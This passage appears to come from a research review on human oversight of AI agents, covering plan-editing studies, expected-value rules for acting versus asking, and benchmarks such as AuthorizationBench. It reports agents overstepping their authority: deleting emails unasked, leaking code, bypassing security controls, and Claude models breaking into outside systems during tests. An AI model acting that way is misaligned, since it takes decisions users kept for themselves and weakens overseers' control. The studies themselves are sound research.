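In the most informative experiment on this question, *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks to do with a GPT-3.5-turbo agent that worked in a simulation. One group could edit the agent's plan before it ran, a second could check and correct each action during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5. The first three tasks in the table came with flawed plans and the last three with correct ones. The four columns on the right give the percentage of correct results.

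| Task | Plan score before editing | Plan score after editing | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
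| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

Editing improved only the currency plan. That plan had put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out just one of them. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few got the right result even so. The last three plans already had the highest score, so editing could not improve them. That explains part of the drop in the average, but the repair plan had room to improve and also got worse. For the alarms, editing clearly reduced the share of correct results.

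Checking the actions made a clear difference only for the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People watching could correct that choice. The four accuracy averages did not differ significantly.

Editing did not make people trust the agent more either, or help them judge when a plan deserved trust. In the two groups that could not edit, people trusted flawed and correct plans alike in about 87 percent of cases. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaws. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and at least 80 percent of people in these groups trusted it. Those who took part in planning also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

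GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, so the agent's own success rates matter little now. How people treated its plans is more likely to hold for newer models.

The user study of AMBIPOM compared two sets of editing tools. Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models at least daily, corrected plans and ran them to answer four questions in each of two sessions. In one session they could only make single edits to the graph and requests about the whole plan. In the other they could also select part of the plan, or merge and split steps with help from the model. They answered 37 of 52 questions correctly (71.2 percent) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63.5 percent) with the additional tools, a difference that could easily be chance. The study found no evidence that richer editing tools produce better plans, though participants found direct editing less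 tiring with the additional tools.

Zeyu He and colleagues also report that participants' trust rose while they checked less. They saw participants test intermediate results early in a session and accept plausible answers later, as they got tired. The evidence for rising trust is weaker because it comes from two different questions. Participants' trust in information from language models in general scored 3.6 out of 7, and their trust in the program to merge and split steps scored 5.5, but they could have given both answers without their trust having changed.

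All these experiments may understate how useful editing is. Each task had a correct answer or a correct series of actions, which the researchers had decided beforehand, so a user who changed the plan to suit a personal preference could gain nothing and might lose points. Yet Magentic-UI's users usually edited plans to suit their preferences, and MAPGEN's operators didn't leave the whole plan to the program partly because scientists had wishes that weren't written down.

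Correcting the machine's mistakes is likely to become a smaller part of the user's work. Zeyu He and colleagues had three models of increasing ability write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the program could not read, GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini wrote 5. When most plans are correct, a user who edits them to fix mistakes has more chances to make a plan worse than to improve it, although a user who knows something the model doesn't can still improve the plans.

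### Changing a plan that is already running

MAPGEN played no part in carrying out its plans. The rover's computer monitored its condition and could avoid some obstacles. If an activity failed, the team learned of it from the data the rover sent back and dealt with it in the next day's plan, which went through the same approval meeting.

Perseverance can change more on its own. Its AutoNav software steers around obstacles between the waypoints, but only within limits, which NASA's map of the second drive marks with pale green boxes. Claude had no role after the commands left Earth, and the drivers could not steer in real time because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. Any change beyond AutoNav's limits would have had to wait for new commands. After a drive, the drivers can study an animation that, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows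 why the rover chose one path over the alternatives.

Magentic-UI can revise its plan during a task. After each round of work, the lead agent checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If not, it writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it. In one safety test, a fake browser update appeared during a task. The system identified the update as fake, wrote a new plan and waited for approval.

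However, approval covers only changes to the plan as written. Within a step, an agent may try something else without telling the lead agent, and Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more than the step described. On three of the four benchmarks they used, the median plan had only two steps, so a single step could cover half the task. If the courier agent's plan contained the step "get the document to the office", switching from a courier to the travelling colleague would not change the plan. The user would hear about the switch only if a separate check for hard-to-undo actions stopped the agent.

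Three participants who asked for a change to a running plan found it excessive to then have to approve the revised plan. Four participants wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and continue from there.

Other systems let the user run one step at a time. In AMBIPOM, the user can run a single task, inspect the result and edit the rest of the plan. Ten of the 13 participants cleaned up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which users and an agent alternate between planning and carrying out steps. Many of its users ran the plan one step at a time because the results gave them ideas for the remaining steps and they could stop a mistake from affecting later ones. Two thought it more efficient to run everything at once and edit afterwards if necessary.

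Going step by step works only while the user is watching. Many people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running in the background, and one said that having to watch it the whole time would defeat its purpose.

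## Whether to act, ask or hand over when a plan fails

A user who has left an agent running in the background won't see a bad idea in time to stop it. When the courier booking fails and the agent thinks of the travelling colleague, it can act on the idea, ask the user about it, hand the whole problem over, or stop. The right choice depends on how likely the idea is to be acceptable, how much harm it would do if it isn't, and how much trouble asking would cause.

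### The expected value of asking

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) analyses such a choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to enter meetings in the calendar. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, to estimate from an email's wording how likely the user was to want this help. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

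If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, acting has the expected utility

*EU*(act) = *p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted),

and doing nothing has a similar formula. Plotted against *p*, both are straight lines, and acting is better to the right of the point where they cross. Asking adds a third line. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted act, but a question before a wanted act is a small nuisance. There are therefore usually two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

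The same rule works for an improvised act if *p* is the probability that the act is acceptable. Suppose that an acceptable act is worth 10, an unacceptable one costs 40, and stopping is worth 0. Asking costs 2 and always gets the right answer, after which the agent acts on a yes and stops on a no. The three options are then worth:

- stop: 0
- act: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40
- ask: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) − 2 = 10*p* − 2

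Asking is better than stopping when 10*p* − 2 > 0, or *p* > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 50*p* − 40 > 10*p* − 2, which gives 40*p* > 38, or *p* > 0.95.

| *p* | Stop | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −35 | Stop |
| 0.70 | 0 | 5 | −5 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0 | 7.8 | 9 | Act |

An agent that is 90 percent sure should still ask. Acting without asking has a one-in-ten chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 4, whereas asking removes that risk and loses 2.

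If asking a question carries a penalty of *c*, the agent should ask when *p* is between *c*/10 and 1 − *c*/40. At a penalty of 6, this range narrows to 0.6–0.85. At a penalty of 8, both limits are 0.8, so the agent should act above 0.8 and stop below it, without asking.

These values are relative to stopping, so a deadline changes them. Suppose a missed delivery becomes worse by 10, and the colleague would deliver the document whether or not the user approved. An acceptable act is now 20 better than stopping, and an unacceptable one is 30 worse. If asking a question again subtracts 2, the agent should ask when the probability that the act is acceptable is between 0.1 and about 0.93. It therefore stops less readily than before and acts without asking slightly more readily. Horvitz similarly notes that the threshold for acting falls when the user is in a hurry and rises when the user is deep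 in another task, because an unwanted act is then more disruptive. A user can be in a hurry and deep in another task at the same time.

Handing over may be better than stopping. If the user could get a result worth 6 without the agent, but the time and trouble of taking over reduce that value by 4, a handover is worth 2 whatever the value of *p*. Asking is then better only when *p* is above 0.4, and below that the agent should hand over.

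The agent can also do only part of the task. Horvitz recommends that an unsure program do less but do it correctly. If LookOut could not find an exact time in a message, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The courier agent could draft a message to the colleague and let the user decide whether to send it.

The example probably understates the value of asking the user, who can only answer yes or no. A real user might reject the colleague and suggest a neighbour who is driving past the office at four.

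### A person who is slow, wrong or tired of questions

The example also assumes an immediate answer. Suppose instead that the user has only a 50 percent chance of answering before the colleague leaves. If the agent asks and stops when no answer comes, asking is worth 5*p* − 2, which is better than stopping only above 0.4. But the agent could also act when no answer comes, which makes sense above 0.8, where acting beats stopping. Asking first is then worthwhile as long as 0.5 × 40(1 − *p*) > 2, or *p* < 0.9. The best policy becomes:

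- below 0.4, stop;
- from 0.4 to 0.8, ask, and stop if there is no answer;
- from 0.8 to 0.9, ask, and act if there is no answer;
- above 0.9, act without asking.

The third policy is open to an agent only if it already has permission for the act, since silence doesn't grant any.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call a policy of this kind a transfer-of-control strategy. They object that earlier systems made rigid, one-shot transfers, in which the agent passed a decision to a person once and had no plan for what to do next. Their strategies are conditional sequences of actions that either transfer the decision between the agent and a person or change the agent's arrangements with the rest of the team so that waiting does less damage. These changes are necessary because, as Scerri and colleagues point out in a companion paper, an agent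 that does nothing while it waits for an answer can disrupt everyone who depends on it.

In the courier example, the agent could ask the colleague to leave fifteen minutes later. Suppose this delay lowers the payoff by 1 but raises the chance of a timely answer from the user from 50 to 80 percent. At *p* = 0.7, asking the user is worth 1.5 without the delay and 2.6 with it. The delay improves the agent's position even though the agent knows no more about whether the user would approve.

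People also give wrong answers. If the user wrongly approves one unacceptable act in ten and wrongly rejects one acceptable act in ten, asking is worth

0.9 × 10*p* − 0.1 × 40(1 − *p*) − 2 = 13*p* − 6,

and the range for asking shrinks from 0.2–0.95 to about 0.46–0.92. If users approve nearly everything, questions are useless. Most people in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted the faulty currency plan, for instance. Trusting a plan is not quite the same as approving an improvised act, but suppose that a user approves 80 percent of unacceptable acts and every acceptable one. Asking is then worth 42*p* − 34, and there is no value of *p* at which it is the best choice. The agent might as well decide alone, which is a good reason to put the doubtful point into the question instead of asking for a general approval.

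Frequent questions can produce exactly this kind of user. Someone who has approved twenty harmless actions may approve the twenty-first without reading it, so the cost of a question includes the damage it does to later answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, a programming agent whose default settings require the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic thinks this shows growing trust, though the figures would look the same if people had grown tired of clicking. Experienced users did not stop watching, however. They interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user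 and the next.)

The timing of an offer or question also matters. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users read a message before opening the calendar. They spent longer on long messages, so he made the program wait longer before offering help with them. An agent with three unsettled questions could save them for the end of the user's meeting, unless one concerns a colleague who will leave before then.

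### An estimate that fails in new situations

To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate *p*. Its estimates are well calibrated if, of the acts it considers 90 percent likely to be acceptable, about 90 percent are. Suppose the courier agent puts *p* at 0.97 and acts, but only 80 percent of such acts turn out to be acceptable. On average it gains nothing, while asking would have been worth 6 each time.

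LookOut's designers could compare its estimates with hundreds of messages of the same kind. An agent that improvises has no such record, because neither the problem nor the solution has come up before. It therefore has the least evidence for *p* when it most needs a good estimate.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested something close to this: whether agents notice that they lack information. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person at any time, and it could pass only by closing every gap. The results for the database tasks were as follows, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts:

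| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model passed more than 10 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The two GPT models seldom asked and started work right away based on their own assumptions. Gemini asked about many of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

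Asking everything at the start would not have helped much. When Claude could read the task but not look in the database, it asked about only 11 percent of the gaps, because most of them became visible only during the work. A failed plan also raises questions that nobody could have asked before the work began.

The test is harder than ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could have filled by searching or guessing, and because tasks average nearly four gaps, an agent that misses one in three will usually fail. Newer models may also do better. But a model that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to lower its estimate of *p*, so it will act if it follows the expected-value rule.

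### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

An agent can also set its threshold from past cases without trusting its own estimates. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a set of answers that will contain the right one with a given probability. Their system, KnowNo, used language models that are now long out of date, but the method works with any model. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The procedure is as follows:

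1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps the options whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from *N* earlier cases in which somebody has marked the right option. Each case *i* gets the score

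*κ*ᵢ = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the right option),

so a high score means that the model did badly. If the user accepts errors in a share *ε* of cases, the program sorts the scores and takes the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, counting from the lowest and rounding the position up. With *q* for that score, the threshold is 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are 19 earlier cases and the user accepts errors in 10 percent of cases. The program uses the eighteenth score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.48 to the colleague, 0.35 to courier B and less than 0.1 to every other option has two options left, so it asks. If it assigned 0.8 to the colleague, it would act.

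The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are ranked. It has an 18 in 20, or 90 percent, chance of falling in the first 18 places, and whenever it does, the options the program keeps include the right one.

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options labelled D and E. KnowNo still reached its target with it, but had to ask in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for a model without that bias. Poor estimates therefore lead to more questions instead of more mistakes. Even with a better model, the robot needed help in 92 percent of 50 trials in which it sorted toy food to a person's taste. It completed 74 percent of the tasks, against a target of 75 percent, compared with 38 percent when it never asked.

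The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The new cases must come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.
- The person must always answer correctly.
- The text that the model reads must mention every relevant object.
- The robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. In a kitchen test it chose correctly in 87 percent of cases but completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

An unforeseen failure violates the first condition. Four hundred deliveries in which the courier turned up don't show what probabilities a model will assign to options it invents when the courier doesn't. Including some failures among the earlier cases isn't enough, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. If plans fail in 5 percent of cases, an agent with a 90 percent guarantee could choose wrongly after every failure and still meet its target. The guarantee also counts all errors equally,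 whether the agent gives a confidential document to the wrong person or picks a slow courier.

Statisticians have adapted conformal prediction to changing conditions. Some versions give more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new one, but this requires knowing how the conditions have changed. Others move the threshold after each mistake, which requires a long series of cases and quick feedback. A single unexpected failure provides neither knowledge of the change nor a long series of cases with feedback.

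Trinh and colleagues instead trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking relevant questions about information it actually lacked. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on one kind of task helped with the other. The model may have learned a general skill of detecting missing information, which an agent needs in a new situation, but such training comes with no guarantee. Until there is a better method, a cautious designer could use a calibrated threshold for familiar choices and have the agent ask before improvising anything it couldn't undo.

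### What each side misses in a handover

An agent that asks a question keeps control of the task and needs only an answer. In a handover, the person takes control and must first find out where the task stands. When the person hands the task back, the agent has to do the same.

Kortenkamp and colleagues' robot traded control with a person on a simulated space station, and it could miss details of the person's work. The person might have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot expected to be tight, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle. Scanning everything again would take too long, so the robot checked only what the person's actions had probably changed. It could also monitor the person with a different sensor from the one it used to monitor its own actions. For example, if somebody had to turn on a device by hand because its electrical control was out of order, a camera could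 watch the switch. Some changes are invisible to every sensor, so Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted the person to be able to tell the robot about them.

A software agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the user takes over, books a courier by telephone, and tells the agent to carry on. The agent finds no booking in its tools, so it makes one, and two drivers arrive. It could have avoided this by asking what the user had done.

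In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies with less and less practice. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested a related effect by having people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought people had most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working on the problem to passively following it. The loss depended heavily on how much control a person had kept.

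Schwarz, in a paper on automated cars, cites findings that a driver may need about 15 seconds to take over from a highly automated system, and that the car may take up to 40 seconds to become fully steady. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, the car travels 450 metres in 15 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40.

One proposed remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved, so that they stay aware of what is happening and can take over more easily. But according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, few studies have systematically tested how the degree of automation affects people's performance, and their results are somewhat mixed. A user who approves every second step may therefore still not be ready to take over.

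An office task moves more slowly than a car, but the user may have more to catch up on. A useful handover at two o'clock would include what failed, what the agent has already tried, who still expects a driver at three, and that the colleague also leaves at three. If the user needs ten minutes to read this and decide, and five more to find the colleague, the agent has to hand over by a quarter to three. After that, the user would take over the task too late to use the colleague.

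### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Most of the data on real use come from programming. Anthropic analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and only 11 percent of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 percent). Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

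*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order, with users interrupting Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. The researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2 percent of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. Users also objected to about 46 percent of its responses after it had finished. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent asked so much less often than in Anthropic's data. SWE-chat covers early adopters who work in public, so its users differ from Anthropic's, and the two studies may also have counted questions differently.

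Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. That may be right, but a 3 percent rate doesn't prove it, because mistakes in code are often easy to undo. If an unacceptable act carries a penalty of 4 instead of 40 in the worked example, the agent should ask only when the probability that the act is acceptable is between 0.2 and 0.5, and act when it is higher. The objections to nearly half of the agents' responses are stronger evidence, but many were reports that something didn't work, and asking first might not have prevented those faults.

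Some users want fewer questions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for moments when a user corrected or objected to the agent. In 38 percent of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, which was the most common type of problem. One such instruction was to stop asking for confirmation, which some agents kept doing after repeated complaints. Users evidently differ in how readily they want an agent to ask questions, and agents don't always adjust even when a user states a preference.

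Models also differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through the work, respectively. By then an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

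A model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to how often it asks when it has to act. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) described an action to ten models and had them choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for information and refusing, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked less often in the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2 percent of the tasks. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the tasks never mentioned permission and also required the models to come up with the action themselves. An agent whose plan has just failed must also come up with its next action without being reminded about permission. Asking also seems to do more than reassure the user. In AuthorizationBench, another test that Pochampally describes, agents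 that asked first exceeded their authority less often.

The expected-value rule implies that agents should ask more readily when a mistake would be worse. Most models moved in that direction. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite didn't change its behaviour in any of the twelve pairs of situations that differed in stakes. These figures are rough, because about half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. When a written rule determined the right choice, the three models Pochampally tested on this decided correctly in at least 97 percent of cases, so their difficulty is with situations that no rule covers.

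Even a well-timed question can get an answer that doesn't settle what the agent should do. Pochampally answered 227 of the agents' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." When the question was a simple request for permission, the agent then acted in 97.5 percent of cases. When it had offered an alternative, it acted in 65 percent, and when it had asked about timing, in 33 percent. Nearly half of the questions were more than simple requests for permission. Suppose the courier agent asks whether to give the document to the colleague, who leaves at three, or wait for a later courier. If the user types "yes" on the way into a meeting, it's still unclear which option the user wants.

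## When an improvised solution goes beyond what was permitted

An agent that asks to try an improvised solution and gets an unclear answer, or no answer, can often carry it out anyway. Whether it may do so depends partly on why the original plan failed.

### A fault or a refusal

Suppose the courier booking failed because the website rejected the agent's login. The password may have expired, or the office manager may have closed the account that morning because the firm is changing couriers. An expired password is an obstacle. It stops a step from working, but nobody decided the agent shouldn't take that step. The closed account is a limit, meaning a decision by someone entitled to make it. An agent may look for a permitted way past an obstacle, but it must respect a limit even if it knows a way past it.

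The website may return the same message in both cases, and a domain model also represents them the same way. Booking has the precondition that the login works, and this precondition is false. A planner responds by looking for an action that makes it true, such as logging in with a different account. That is fine if the firm gave the agent a spare account, but not if the account belongs to another employee.

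A designer could add permission to the model as one more precondition, so that the agent can take an action *a* in a state *s* only if

pre(*a*) ∪ {permitted(*a*)} ⊆ *s*.

If permission were a precondition of an action, the planner would treat it as another fact to bring about. This does no harm if only an answer from the user can make the fact true, but an agent that can also edit its own settings can plan to give itself permission. The precondition also doesn't help much with improvised actions, because they are new to the model and nobody has recorded whether they are permitted.

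Other messages in the courier example are just as ambiguous:

| What the agent sees | If it is an obstacle | If it is a limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Login failed" | The password has expired | The firm has withdrawn the agent's access |
| "Price not accepted" | The agent entered the wrong weight | The finance department has capped the price of a booking |
| No reply from the colleague | The colleague hasn't read the message | The colleague doesn't want to carry the document |

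When judging an agent's workaround, it helps to ask whether the person who set the restriction would object to it. If the finance department capped the price of a booking to save money, it won't mind a cheaper courier, but it would object if the agent split one expensive booking into two that each fall under the cap, even though the website would accept them.

If the agent does not know whether there is such a person, it can read the full error message, try the same login once more, or check whether the firm still uses that courier. If there turns out to be a limit, none of these steps would break it, but trying other people's logins would. Neither ToolMaze nor CreativityBench distinguishes between these two kinds of action, and CreativityBench gives credit for using an object regardless of who owns it.

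### Acts the user would probably have approved

Some limits on an agent's authority don't prevent it from acting. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived some threads and deleted some promotional messages. The user loses nothing important and might have agreed to every deletion. Zhang and colleagues still consider this a failure, because the agent made a decision that the user had kept for themselves.

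One objection is that asking for permission is pointless when the answer will be yes. But agents can't easily predict the answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Across all three versions of the experiment, people who had to decide on these seven actions approved them at the following rates:

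| Action beyond the request | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 98 of 109 (90%) |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 53 of 109 (49%) |
| Read private messages | 48 of 101 (48%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 45 of 101 (45%) |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 47 of 109 (43%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 45 of 107 (42%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 35 of 109 (32%) |

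An assistant could think of each of these as a favour and assume that the user would agree. It would usually be right about the phone call, but wrong at least half the time about everything else. A needless call does so little harm that the expected-value rule might favour making it without asking, though the user may still want to decide.

The user also can't authorize the use of things that belong to other people. Even a clear yes from the user would not permit the agent to book through another employee's courier account. To send the document with the travelling colleague, the agent needs the user's permission to hand it over and the colleague's agreement to carry it.

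### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, published in October 2026, to measure how often agents go beyond what a user has authorized, whether or not they do any harm. They collected 44 documented cases from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. For each case they wrote an authorization contract,

𝒜 = (*I*, *C*, *O*),

where *I* is the user's instruction, *C* the set of outcomes that count as completing the task, and *O* the set of actions that go beyond the authorization. A run completes the task if it achieves at least one outcome in *C*, and it oversteps if it includes at least one action in *O*. In one case, the user wants the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply. It has therefore completed the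 task and overstepped.

The researchers turned the 44 cases into tasks and produced 242 more by changing the setting, stakes or pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. The test environment doesn't block the actions in *O*. It includes a simulated user who answers only when asked and accepts only proposals that fit the instruction.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2 percent, and completed the task in 1,209 of those.

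| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Asked the user before completing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 30.0% |

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built every task around a known case of overstepping and included something that would tempt or mislead the agent, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. However, the benchmark misses any overstepping actions that aren't listed in the contract.

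Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent of runs) as at low effort (19.3 percent), but the effect varied by model. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less (13.9 percent, down from 17.0) and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6 percent, up from 16.2). Whether overstepping would do direct harm also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8 percent when it would not, a gap that could be due to chance.

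In another 87 pairs, one task put the agent under malicious pressure, such as a planted command, and the other put it under ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction. Agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 percent under malicious pressure. Developers have worked hard to make models ignore planted commands, which may explain the gap, since a vague instruction contains no attack for an agent to recognize.

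The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. In 24.3 percent of these 720 sets of three runs, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run independently had a 19.2 percent chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47 percent. Overstepping therefore seems concentrated in particular tasks for particular agents, so developers could find many of these cases by testing.

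#### Whether asking helps

Agents asked the user a question before completing the task in 31.8 percent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and 21.6 percent of the others. The difference remained when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of work, but it doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping. A task with an obvious boundary might both prompt the agent to ask and be easier to complete without overstepping.

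Many of the questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an overstep, the agent first asked after it had already overstepped. In the other 99, it asked first and overstepped later. Those 99 are about 5 percent of the 2,034 runs in which the agent asked before any overstep. The 5 percent makes asking look more effective than the 14 percent does, but it overstates how well asking works, because an agent that oversteps immediately has no chance to ask first.

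Real users would also answer differently from the simulated user, which refused every action in *O*. Yan's participants approved half of the requests that went beyond the task. Asking therefore protects the user's right to decide, but it doesn't always keep the agent within the original request.

#### What the benchmark omits about failed plans

Every task in AuthorizationBench has a permitted way to complete it, so none of the benchmark's 14 kinds of pressure is a step that fails with no permitted alternative. The closest are a permitted procedure that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and a service that no longer works as its documentation describes. The researchers don't report separate rates for these two.

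The benchmark therefore measures how often agents overstep when they don't need to. If every courier on the list is fully booked, the agent can no longer finish the task by a route it already knows. It may then be more likely to overstep, or more likely to notice that it should ask, so the 19.2 percent is not an estimate for that situation.

### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had not done a task as the user expected. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories. Agents took a consequential action without asking in 4.2 percent of the reports and asked needlessly in 1.2 percent. They did work outside the task in 7.5 percent and bypassed a security control to continue in 1.3 percent.

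These figures are shares of complaints, not of tasks. In a survey of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found no relation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many participants had experienced it. Reddit may also undercount the more serious failures, because participants thought these were generally harder to notice, whereas a needless question is obvious.

The survey's severity ratings are more useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated bypassing a security control at 4.2, the highest of any category, and asking unnecessary questions at 1.9, among the lowest. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but the gap is large enough to support the assumption that an unacceptable act usually does much more harm than an unnecessary question.

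### Anthropic's disclosures

Better evidence about agents whose permitted routes have failed comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope, and they said that there was no internet access, when in fact a configuration mistake had left it available.

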